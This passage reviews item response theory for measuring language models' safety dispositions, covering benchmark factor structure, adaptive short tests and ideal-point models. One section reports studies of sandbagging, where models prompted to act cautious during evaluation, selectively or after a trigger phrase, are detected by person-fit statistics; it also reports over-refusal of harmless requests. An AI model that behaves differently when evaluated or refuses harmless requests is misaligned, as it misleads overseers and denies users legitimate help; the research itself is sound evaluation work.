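*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of these versions for dispositions, using 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. Fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discriminations on all eight. The one-parameter model still scored better on seven benchmarks under BIC, a stricter criterion that penalizes every extra parameter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty and use the two-parameter model throughout.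 Under a more lenient criterion, adding the floor improved the fit on one benchmark, and adding the ceiling improved it on none.

A prediction test by Stewart and colleagues gives some support to the stricter criterion. They used the answers of 81 models to 398 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest. The one-parameter model assigned the hidden answers a typical (geometric mean) probability of 72%, compared with 63% for the two-parameter model. Items almost certainly differ in discrimination, but 81 models may be too few to estimate by how much.

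Rating scales need a further extension, because an answer from 1 to 5 is not simply a pass or a failure. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* describes the *graded response model*, which keeps one discrimination per item and adds a difficulty for each step on the scale. (The full reference is *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025).) It can be written as

$$P(Y \ge h) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_h)\big)$$

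where Y is the rating and b_h is the trait level at which a rating of h or more becomes as likely as not. Suppose "I worry about things" has a = 1.5 and steps at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. A respondent at θ = 0 gives at least a 4 with probability σ(−0.75), or 32%, and a 5 with probability σ(−3), or 5%. Subtracting gives a 27% chance of exactly 4. At θ = 1 that chance is 50%.

Safety researchers often reduce graded judgments to two values instead of using a graded model. Spagliardi and colleagues count an answer as safe only if the judge put it in the highest safety category, so a slightly unsafe answer and a disastrous one both score 0. Stewart and colleagues do much the same. They accept the loss of detail because a graded model would have to estimate several steps per item from the same small group of language models.

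### The assumptions behind the formula

Perrett and Kanopka list three assumptions of the two-parameter model, each of which can fail for language models: P always rises with θ, a single trait accounts for the answers, and answers are independent of one another once θ is known.

An item's curve can fall as ability rises because the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items on which stronger models do worse, using 114 models and seven benchmarks of preferences, knowledge and mathematics. They fitted each item twice, once assuming that the strongest models almost always match the key (a ceiling of 1) and once assuming that they almost never do (a ceiling of 0). GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 items with the strongest evidence for a ceiling of 0 had a wrong label.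 One wrong label marked an answer as the better one although it claimed that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

When a test measures a disposition, a falling curve can be correct. For example, if a safety test rewards a model for answering a harmless question about knives, a model so cautious that it refuses everything will fail that item. Other items have hill-shaped curves because models with either too little or too much of the disposition fail them.

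Stewart and colleagues tested the single-trait assumption on HarmBench, which mixes direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The best one-trait model gave hidden answers a typical probability of 72%, and a model with a separate trait for each kind of request reached 77%. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a language model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it has memorized, which has little to do with a tendency to refuse. Without the copyright items, a two-trait model still predicted better than a one-trait model in all five repetitions, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%, so one trait is a fair approximation for these items.

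The third assumption, *local independence*, is that a model's answers to different items are statistically independent once θ is fixed. If a model at a given θ refuses each of two requests with probability 50%, it should refuse both 25% of the time. If the second request is a rewording of the first and the model always gives both the same answer, it refuses both 50% of the time, which violates the assumption. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that the assumption matters even for models that keep no memory between questions, because the dependence does not come from memory.

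Near-duplicate prompts make a test look more precise than it is. Ten independent requests with a = 1.5 and b = 0 have a total information of 5.6 at θ = 0, which gives a standard error of 0.42. If the ten are rewordings that a model always answers alike, they provide only as much information as one request, so the true standard error is 1.33, but the formula still gives 0.42. Near-duplicates can also disrupt estimation. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two items with nearly identical answers can make a standard fitting program break down.

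Items can depend on each other even when they don't resemble each other. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 reasoning questions. After accounting for each model's overall performance and each question's difficulty, they mapped which questions suited which models. Questions often clustered by their correct answer. In a task about following directions, the 145 questions whose answer is "No" formed one group and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" formed another. A model that leans towards "No" gets many answers right together, for a reason unrelated to its skill. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of such leanings, two models whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking. A disposition test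 in which "No" is always the safe answer would have the same weakness.

### Estimating items and respondents together

The worked examples treated a and b as known, but with a new benchmark, researchers have to estimate each item's a and b and each model's θ from one table of answers. Takayama and Shimizu start with rough guesses, then alternate between finding the best θ for each model with the item parameters fixed and finding the best a and b for each item with θ fixed, until the estimates stop changing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume that θ follows a bell curve across models, estimate the item parameters by averaging over that curve, and then compute each model's θ.

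The scale for the trait, θ, has no natural zero or unit. Researchers usually set the average θ in their sample to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so a θ of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the models in the study. Comparing it with a θ from a later generation of models requires linking the two scales first.

A safety benchmark may also have thousands of items but fewer than 200 models, whereas a human exam may have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, each model answered up to 5,067 usable items, but each item had at most 192 answers from which to estimate both its difficulty and its discrimination. Takayama and Shimizu found in simulations that errors in θ shrink with the square root of the number of items, and errors in a and b with the square root of the number of models. Halving the error of the item parameters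 therefore takes four times as many models. Adding items, repeated runs or close relatives of models already in the sample barely helps. Land and Bikel left out models whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's.

With few respondents, the best-fitting discrimination can be infinite. Suppose four models have θ of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the lower two fail an item with b = 0 while the upper two pass. The probability of this outcome is 0.26 if a = 1, 0.65 if a = 3 and 0.99 if a = 10. It keeps rising with a, so an estimation program that looks for the best fit never reaches a maximum. An item's estimated difficulty can diverge in the same way if nearly every model passes or fails it.

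The usual remedy is *regularization*, which penalizes implausibly extreme values. To check how much it helps, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how well those items discriminated in the other. Without regularization, the items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, so most of their apparent discrimination was due to chance. With regularization, they kept 68% and 76%.

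The improvement is real in one sense, but retention is an incomplete test of accuracy. Regularization pulls the estimates in both halves towards the same plausible values, which raises retention even if the estimates are no more accurate. The one-parameter model would score 100% on this test, because it gives all items the same discrimination in each half once both are on a common scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that regularization left most of the estimates unchanged, which suggests it mainly removed the extreme ones. A harder test is whether the selected items work on models that weren't used to select them.

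### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave 5,255 items to 192 models. The models ranged from one billion to about a trillion parameters, and the newest were from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered each item once at temperature zero, and the researchers scored each answer 1 or 0 using the benchmark's prescribed method. After dropping items that all models answered alike, they estimated a separate θ for every model on every benchmark.

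They then asked how many *factors* (dimensions inferred from the correlations among tests) these estimates reflect. For the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | What the scores reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Refusing harmful requests |
| | OR-Bench-Hard, at the opposite end | Answering harmless requests that look harmful |
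| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Truthful answers; refusing harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Refusing harmful requests; handling health requests in context |

The clearest result is that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Models with a high θ on HarmBench also had a high θ on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89, but both correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Averaging the benchmarks into a general safety score hides this pattern. A model that refuses every request would get 100% on HarmBench, 100% on SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67%. Adding another benchmark of harmful requests would raise the average to 75% without any change in the model.

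Benchmarks scored in opposite directions cancel each other out when averaged. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the three scores without reversing any of them, 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the ranking of the models with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 after they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three scores measured strictness.

The number of factors is less certain. Three factors did best on two of the statistical criteria, but two factors did best on a variant of one of those criteria, and no solution was satisfactory on another measure of fit. When the researchers analysed the items directly instead of the eight benchmark scores, the best BIC was also for two factors. They conclude that there are at least two dimensions and use the third to describe further structure.

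They also caution that the factor names summarize which benchmarks go together and are "not necessarily validated constructs". For example, the contextual-harm factor rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by string matching, which looks for particular phrases in the text. A model that refuses in unusual words would lose points on both, so the factor might partly reflect how models phrase their refusals. The truthfulness factor groups TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, which is odd because Do-Not-Answer is a benchmark of harmful requests.

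Spagliardi and colleagues took a simpler approach, estimating one "latent safety ability" per benchmark without examining how these abilities relate to each other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also assumed one trait within each benchmark, so Stewart and colleagues' result for HarmBench bears on both studies. It probably matters less for Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose 296 HarmBench items appear to leave out the copyright requests.

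Spagliardi and colleagues offer as support that their statistical model reproduces the ranking of language models by raw score and the share of them that pass each item. Neither check can establish a single trait, because a formula with a separate difficulty for each item can match the pass rates even if the items measure several things. They acknowledge that safety may not be one trait, since a language model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to other attacks. One of their benchmarks, WMDP-Bio, also fails to separate disposition from capability. It asks multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon and counts correct answers as unsafe, so a language model can get a high "safety ability" by knowing little biology.

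### Short and adaptive tests

Once researchers have estimated the items' parameters, they can test new models with far fewer items. tinyBenchmarks and metabench reduced capability leaderboards to between 1% and 3% of their items, and Fluid Benchmarking added adaptive item selection.

An *adaptive test* chooses each item based on the answers so far. Suppose the tester first assumes that θ is around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The most informative item then has a difficulty near 0, so the tester gives one with that difficulty and a = 1.5. The model passes, and the estimate rises to 0.49. The next item has a difficulty of 0.5. The model fails it, and the estimate falls to 0.13, with a standard error of 0.69. The test continues until the error is small enough or the budget runs out. Every model gets a different set of items, but the estimates remain on one scale.

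Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the item parameters from three quarters of the models and tried the short tests on the rest. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items, 97 to 99% fewer than in the full benchmarks, predicted the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items and reproduced the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage over random items fell to 4 to 21% at 25 items, and at 50 items random subsets did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For the average of all eight benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, random subsets needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones, and beyond 100 items the two methods differed little.

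They also built three fixed 25-item tests, one for each factor. Selecting the items reduced the error from 0.062 with random items to 0.047 for refusal strictness, but only from 0.067 to 0.065 for contextual harm.

Spagliardi and colleagues measured how well short tests reproduce the full ranking of ten held-out models. The table gives the shortest adaptive test that reached a rank correlation of 0.90, the correlation for a random test of the same length, and the greatest length at which the adaptive test still had an advantage.

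| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive items for 0.90 | Random test of that length | Adaptive advantage lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 | 38 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 | 260 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 | 9 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 | 63 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 | 234 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.97 | 68 |

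The adaptive method's most instructive failure was on SafetyBench, where it stood at 0.82 after 3,000 items, while random selection reached 0.90 with about 556. Only 29 models took this benchmark, and ten were set aside, which left 19 for estimating the discriminations of more than 11,000 items. An adaptive test selects items with high estimated discriminations, and with so few models, many of the highest estimates are likely to be flukes. The small number of models cannot be the whole explanation, since the adaptive method worked on WMDP-Bio with the same number, but WMDP-Bio has far fewer items and so fewer chances for flukes.

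The two studies disagree about HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues found no benefit from adaptive selection at 17 items. They had fewer models, used a different version of the benchmark and judged success by ranking alone. Both studies give good evidence that a test can use fewer items, but much of that reduction is possible because the benchmarks are redundant, and drawing items at random would achieve it too. A short test also keeps the faults of the full one, so if the full score mixes several dispositions, a score from ten well-chosen items will mix them too.

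### Answers that do not fit the estimated trait

Because IRT gives a probability for every answer, it can also show when a model's answers form an unlikely pattern. Suppose four requests have a = 1.5 and difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One model refuses the two with low difficulty and another refuses the two with high difficulty. Both have an estimated θ of 0. At that level, the probability of the first model's answers is 61%, and the probability of the second model's is less than 0.01%.

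*Person-fit statistics* express this as a number. The version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use is

$$l_z = \frac{l - E(l)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(l)}}$$

where l is the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers, and E(l) and Var(l) are its expected value and variance for a respondent at that θ. The two models in the example have l_z of 0.7 and −6.7. Strongly negative values indicate a pattern that the estimated trait does not explain. In human exams, this can be a sign of cheating or careless answering.

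For language models, the worry is *sandbagging*, in which a model behaves differently during an evaluation than it otherwise would. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated it with system prompts that told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every request in *uniform* runs, while in *selective* runs it applied only to the kind of harm the model handled worst, or only when a particular phrase appeared. They set the threshold so the statistic would flag 10% of ordinary models.

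| Instruction to be cautious | Median rise in θ | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| On every request | 1.69 | 35% |
| On the weakest kind of harm, or after a trigger phrase | 0.24 to 0.35 | 90% to 97% |

The fit check mostly misses uniform caution because a model that refuses more of everything looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ. An auditor needs an earlier estimate of θ from the same model to catch it. Comparing that estimate with the result of a new 40-item test flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together caught 94 to 97% of runs of every kind.

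These rates come from about 30 runs of each kind and from models that were following a prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that models trained to sandbag might vary their answers more cleverly and be harder to detect. If one model in a hundred were sandbagging selectively, the person-fit check would flag about ten models that weren't sandbagging for each one that was. Some of those wrongly flagged models might have an unusual mixture of dispositions, such as strictness about weapons and leniency about fraud, which a single θ cannot represent.

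Another check compares individual answers instead of θ. Of the 8,911 pairs among 134 models, 41 were too close in θ on every benchmark for a 40-item test to tell apart, but even these pairs typically disagreed on about a thousand items. Comparing answers can therefore reveal when a provider has changed a model without changing its name. One service's results on TruthfulQA differed on 34% of items from its results two months earlier, while repeated sampling would account for about 2%. A tester who treated everything under that name as one respondent would have estimated a single θ from the answers of two different systems.

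## Dispositions of which a model can have too much

The two-parameter model assumes that more of a trait always makes the scored outcome more likely. This suits abilities, because people who get better at arithmetic don't get worse at easy sums. The assumption fails for risk aversion when the tester scores whether respondents choose the best option. Given a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, reckless respondents choose the chance of $500 and very risk-averse respondents take the $10, so both miss the best option, the chance of $30. The probability of choosing the best option therefore rises with risk aversion and then falls.

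The shape of the curve also depends on what the tester scores. In the same item, the probability of taking the certain $10 always rises with risk aversion, so the ordinary model could describe it. The probability of refusing a dangerous request also rises with caution. The curve rises and then falls when the tester scores whether the respondent did well and the item lets a respondent fail by having either too little or too much of the trait. Suppose a user asks how to store bleach safely and how to turn it into a toxic gas. A good reply answers only the first question. A model with too little caution answers both, and one with too much refuses both.

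### Ideal-point models

Psychologists who measure attitudes have long used hill-shaped curves. Tay and Ng (2018), in *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs*, compare an ability item to a hurdle that a stronger respondent is more likely to clear. People who rate a statement about themselves instead look for a match with their own position, and they can reject the statement because it is too far to either side.

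Andrich (1995), in *Hyperbolic Cosine Latent Trait Models for Unfolding Direct Responses and Pairwise Preferences*, gives the example "I think capital punishment is necessary but I wish it were not". Both firm opponents and enthusiastic supporters of capital punishment disagree with this statement. Coombs, who studied such answers in the 1960s, called the respondent's own position the *ideal point*. He called the analysis *unfolding* because a plain "disagree" folds two opposite reasons into one answer, and the analyst has to separate them.

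In an early version of the model, Andrich (1988), in *The application of an unfolding model of the PIRT type*, made agreement depend on the squared distance between person and statement. The 1995 version gives each statement a location δ and a half-width ζ:

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{e^{\zeta}}{e^{\zeta}+e^{\theta-\delta}+e^{\delta-\theta}}$$

The three terms in the denominator correspond to agreeing, disagreeing from above and disagreeing from below. For a statement with δ = 0 and ζ = 2, a respondent at θ = 0 has a 79% chance of agreeing, one at −2 or 2 has a 50% chance, and one at −4 or 4 has a 12% chance. An answer to this statement therefore can't distinguish a respondent at −4 from one at 4, so the tester also needs statements at other locations.

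*A General Item Response Theory Model for Unfolding Unidimensional Polytomous Responses* (Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin, 2000) extended the approach to rating scales and let discrimination vary between items. Simulations in *The Generalized Graded Unfolding Model* (1998), an earlier report on the same model, needed about 750 respondents to estimate item parameters accurately, while the largest study of language models' safety dispositions had 192.

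Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, object that the extended model's curves are symmetric, so agreement has to fall equally fast on both sides of the peak. The extended model also assumes that people at both extremes reject the statement. If both groups endorse it, as they might with "undocumented immigration is an important issue", the analyst has to reverse the coding by hand before fitting the model. Lei and Rodriguez's model allows asymmetric curves and, for yes-or-no items, becomes an ordinary rising-curve model when one side of the curve moves off to infinity.

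It is less clear how much the choice of curve matters in practice. Tay and Ng describe research on whether workers can be too conscientious to perform well. Just under half of the studies in one review found that performance declined at high levels of conscientiousness, and all of them had used ordinary scoring. In new data from consulting firms, ideal-point scoring showed the decline for every measure of performance, while ordinary scoring showed it for 37.5% or 75% of them. But in simulations where respondents had rising curves, ideal-point scoring sometimes produced a false curved relationship, which bent upwards instead of showing a decline. *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items* takes the more conservative position that rising curves are simpler to estimate and generally work well for personality tests.

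### A product of two logistic curves

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapt the idea to language models and to success on tasks. Each item has an ideal band of the disposition, which they call a *demand interval* and write as [b_l, b_u]. A respondent needs enough of the disposition to be above the lower bound and little enough to be below the upper one. Each condition gets a logistic curve, and the model multiplies them:

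$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

With A = 1 and a = 1, this is nearly Andrich's formula. If m is the middle of the interval and r half its width, the product equals

$$\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{-r}+e^{\theta-m}+e^{m-\theta}}$$

which has only the extra term e⁻ʳ in the denominator.

The plain product has a fault when the outcome is success on a task. For the narrow interval [0.5, 1.5], the probability at the centre is σ(0.5)², or 39%, so even a respondent with exactly the right disposition would usually fail. Dividing by 0.39 raises the peak to 100%, but it also raises the probability at the two bounds to 94%, and the bounds then no longer mark where success becomes doubtful. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore make the slope steeper for narrow intervals before they rescale the peak:

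$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sigma(a'r)^2}$$

For [0.5, 1.5], r is 0.5 and the slope rises from 1 to 7.39, so the probability is 100% at the centre and 52% at the bounds. For a = 1, the probability at the bounds provably stays between 50% and 57% whatever the width.

The interval [−2, 4] is an example with a more ordinary width. Its centre is 1 and r = 3, so a' = e^(1/3) = 1.40 and A = 1.03. At θ = −2 the first logistic curve is 0.5 and the second is almost exactly 1, so P = 1.03 × 0.5 = 0.52.

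| Probability of success | θ = −4 | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product, a = 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Divided by its peak | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Slope adjusted, then divided by its peak | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1 |

The other side mirrors these values, with 0.52 at θ = 4 and 0.06 at θ = 6.

The ordinary two-parameter model is the special case in which the upper bound goes to infinity, so that no amount of the disposition is too much. The second logistic curve then becomes 1 everywhere. The half-width r also goes to infinity, so e^(1/r) goes to 1, a' goes to a, and A goes to 1. This leaves σ(a(θ − b_l)), with the lower bound b_l as the difficulty. If the lower bound goes to minus infinity instead, the result is a falling curve.

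At the opposite extreme, the formula is undefined because it divides by r, and r = 0. An example is the interval [0, 0], which only a perfectly neutral respondent satisfies. In the limit as r approaches 0, the slope becomes infinite, and a respondent at θ = 0.01 would be certain to fail.

### What the width of an interval means

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain width using the example of a system that must pick the pot with more money but has a preference between red and blue. Positive values of θ represent a preference for red. In the first item, the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, so a slight preference for red is enough to make the system choose wrongly. In the second, the blue pot holds $200, and only a strong preference for red would outweigh the extra $100. Systems therefore succeed on the second item over a wider range of θ. A system that prefers blue succeeds on both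 items, which is why the peak should be 1 whatever the width.

Strictly, neither item has a lower bound, because a preference for blue cannot cause a mistake, however strong it is. Adding a third option gives an item both a lower and an upper bound. One test item offers a red car that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2. The yellow car is best, and a strong preference for either of the other colours leads to failure. The item's interval is [−2, +2]. This symmetry is somewhat surprising, since the yellow car beats the red one by 10% and the blue one by 42%, so a preference for blue ought to have to be stronger to cause failure. A scale of whole numbers may be too coarse to show this difference.

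### Rubrics in place of estimated difficulties

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote a *rubric* for each disposition, describing seven levels from −3 to +3 with examples, and had GPT-4.1 use it to set the bounds for each item. In ordinary IRT, researchers would estimate the bounds from the answers of many respondents. GPT-4.1 first identifies the unbiased option. It then works down from level 0, checking whether a respondent at −1, −2 or −3 would still choose that option more than half the time. The last level that passes is the lower bound. It finds the upper bound in the same way.

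In one item, a researcher can apply for a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble has an expected value of $387, so the guaranteed $500 is best. GPT-4.1 gave the item the interval [−1, +3]. By this judgment, a mildly risk-seeking respondent would still take the $500, but a strongly risk-seeking one would gamble.

The upper bound is +3 only because the scale ends there. Even the most risk-averse respondent would take the guaranteed $500, but if the fit uses this bound unchanged, the formula predicts that a model at θ = 3 will take the money only 54% of the time. An infinite upper bound would avoid the problem.

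Once the intervals are fixed, θ is the only unknown, and one model's answers are enough to estimate it. In a simulation with 1,000 random intervals and a true θ of −1.5, the θ that made the answers most likely was −1.51. A simpler method, choosing the point whose surrounding intervals had the highest success rate, gave −1.09.

Both methods depend on items that show whether a model fails because it has too little of the disposition or too much. A model is equally likely to fail the item with the interval [−2, 4] at θ = −4 and at θ = 6, but if it passes another item with the interval [−6, −2], the higher value is practically impossible. If a model fails every item, the tester has no passed item to show the direction of failure.

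### Twelve models at seven prompted levels

The experiments covered four dispositions: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. The 1,412 items were easy three-option questions, chosen so that answers would rarely depend on a model's capability. The twelve models were GPT-4o, o1 and ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all at least a generation older than the GPT-5.4 class.

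Each model took each test eight times, once without a system prompt and once under each of seven prompts, each of which incited a different level from −3 to +3. The +3 prompt for risk aversion called for an absolute preference for certainty, and the 0 prompt ruled out any systematic preference. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then correlated the seven incited levels with the seven estimates of θ.

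| Disposition | Models with a correlation of 0.9 or more | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 12 of 12 | 0.92 |
| Risk aversion | 11 of 12 | 0.41 |
| Extraversion | 4 of 12 | 0.12 |
| Ultracrepidarianism | 10 of 12 | 0.72 |

Of the 48 correlations, 37 were at least 0.9, so the estimates mostly rose and fell with the levels set by the prompts. A high correlation does not show that the estimates matched those levels. For Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, the correlation for ultracrepidarianism was 0.95, but the estimates ranged only from −1.64 to −0.18. The model scored on the reserved side of zero even when told to give an opinion on everything.

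Some of the low correlations come from single estimates at the wrong end of the scale. The reasoning version of Qwen 3-4B scored 3.64 on risk aversion when told to be strongly risk-seeking, almost the same as the 3.63 it scored when told to avoid all risk. Without that estimate, its correlation would be 0.89 instead of 0.41. Nemotron, whose correlation for extraversion was 0.12, scored 2.74 when told to be as introverted as possible, which is very extraverted on this scale. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues interpret these results as resistance to the prompts or as responses that don't follow the order of the prompted levels. An old ambiguity in unfolding models could also explain them. If a language model fails nearly every item, a θ far above the intervals fits the failures about as well as one far below them.

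One fit, for o1 at level −3 of ultracrepidarianism, gave no usable estimate. It put θ at −13.68 with a standard error of 393. Estimates become this extreme when moving θ further from zero keeps improving the fit, as it would for a model that failed every item. Excluding this estimate raises o1's correlation from 0.72 to above 0.95.

### Gains in predicting success

If dispositions affect performance, information about them should help predict which items a model will pass. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this with random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees. One version used 18 annotations of the capabilities each item demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. Another also used the item's annotations for dispositions.

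They compared the versions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a classifier scores a random item the model passed higher than a random item it failed. If the passed items score 0.9 and 0.6 and the failed ones 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs of a passed and a failed item are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

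The first test used 360 questions, half of which a model should decline because the accompanying text didn't answer them. Adding the annotation for ultracrepidarianism raised the AUROC by just under 0.02 on average. The second test used six existing benchmarks not designed around a disposition, including the LSAT (a law-school admission test) and questions from civil-service exams. When the classifiers predicted results on a benchmark left out of their training, the disposition annotations raised the AUROC by 0.019 (p = 0.007), with gains for 10 of 12 models. When training and test items came from the same six benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.38).

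A gain of 0.019 means about two more pairs in a hundred are in the right order. The p-value also treats the twelve models as independent, although they come from four families and were all tested on the same six benchmarks. Different benchmarks could give a different result.

The test also provides less evidence about θ than about the items, because the additional inputs were the items' annotated intervals, not the estimated θ or the two-sided curve. The gain is evidence that the annotations carry information about why a model fails an item, but not that a model's θ from one test predicts its success on another.

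Results from the same classifiers do support using two bounds per item. An item that requires no particular disposition and one that requires exact neutrality both have a midpoint of 0, so the midpoint alone cannot distinguish them. Replacing the intervals with their midpoints lowered the AUROC in all six comparisons on the first test (five significantly) and in all three on unseen benchmarks (two significantly).

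### A battery of 28 dispositions

Romero and colleagues applied the same method to the 28 dispositions in their October 2026 battery, which they group into survival, needs, personality, influence and values. In their rubric for risk aversion, a mildly risk-seeking respondent gives up about a fifth of the expected value for a chance at a bigger prize, and an extreme one almost entirely ignores expected value.

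GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 items, each meant to separate two neighbouring levels. For example, an item meant to identify respondents below −2 has the intended interval [−2, +3]. GPT-5.1 then annotated every item without seeing its intended interval. Excluding two unreadable annotations, both annotated bounds matched the intended ones exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level for 83.2%.

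| Intended interval and its mirror image | Both bounds exact | Both bounds at most one level off |
|---|---|---|
| [−3, 0] and [0, +3] | 8.8% and 7.7% | 71.8% and 62.5% |
| [−3, +1] and [−1, +3] | 33.4% and 21.0% | 89.8% and 82.7% |
| [−3, +2] and [−2, +3] | 52.5% and 59.7% | 96.5% and 96.0% |

The 83.2% is a weaker result than it seems. The six intervals are equally common, so an annotator that could tell only which end of the scale an item was about, and always answered [−3, +1] or [−1, +3], would match exactly on 33.3% of items and be within one level on all of them. GPT-5.1 did worse on both measures. It still distinguished levels to some extent, giving the interval [−3, +2] to 52.5% of the items intended to have it but to at most 28.2% of those intended to have [−3, 0]. The 28.2% is the share of [−3, 0] items that it missed by more than one level.

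This check compares two language models' judgments of the items. It doesn't estimate θ for any model, and Romero and colleagues say there is no ground truth about the right intervals.

Every intended interval in the battery reaches one end of the scale, so no item was designed to be failed both by models with too much of a disposition and by models with too little. Each item's success curve should therefore only rise or only fall within the scale. An ordinary two-parameter model with forward- and reverse-keyed items could describe such data, and the battery as designed is of little use for testing whether the hill-shaped curve is needed.

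### Prompted levels and standing dispositions

A sceptic can object that the experiments measured how well the model follows instructions. The prompt for strong risk aversion told the model to choose the safer option unless the risky one had more than twice its expected value. A model that applies this rule will score near +2, because the scale's levels describe much the same rule. If so, the correlation shows that the model can follow instructions and that the scale can detect this, but the model's tendency without instructions remains unknown.

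Romero-Alvarado and colleagues reasonably reply that a measuring instrument should respond when someone changes the quantity it measures. A disposition scale that missed an instruction to be reckless would be as useless as a thermometer that gave the same reading in ice and in boiling water. A company that lets customers write their own system prompts would also benefit from knowing how far a prompt can push a model. But passing this check is necessary, not sufficient, for measuring a standing disposition.

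The runs without a system prompt bear more directly on the objection, and their results are mixed. For ultracrepidarianism, pseudo-R², a measure of how well the fitted curve accounts for the answers, lay between 0.29 and 0.62 for the twelve models. For risk aversion it lay between −0.03 and 0.12 for eleven of them, so θ explained almost none of the variation in their answers. A low value is partly expected for an unbiased model, which should pass nearly every item and leave little variation to explain. Still, a low value gives no reason to trust small differences in θ between such models.

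Llama 3.2 was the exception, with a pseudo-R² of 0.46 and an estimate of −2.79, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe as extreme risk-seeking. The same model scored 1.33 under the prompt that ruled out any preference and −0.27 under the prompt for maximum risk-seeking. The −2.79 is hard to interpret as a fixed inclination that prompts raise or lower, because the model appeared less risk-seeking when told to seek maximum risk than it did with no prompt.

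A claim about a disposition requires evidence from varied situations, and the items provide this variation because the expected-value gap differs from one to the next. But Voudouris and colleagues also expect a propensity to be stable, and showing this would require unprompted runs that give similar estimates with other items and wordings.

### Intervals set by a language model

Another objection is that when a language model is the annotator, its mistakes, and possibly its own dispositions, directly affect the scale. In the first study, GPT-4.1 both set the intervals and judged which option each model had chosen. If it overestimates how tempting a gamble is, every model that declines the gamble will look more risk-averse.

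Anyone can check a risk-aversion annotation with arithmetic, but the October rubric still contradicts itself on one. For a choice between a certain $100 and a 50% chance of $201, it gives the interval [0, 0] in one place and an interval with no lower bound in another. The second is right, because the gamble has the higher expected value and a risk-seeking respondent would also take it.

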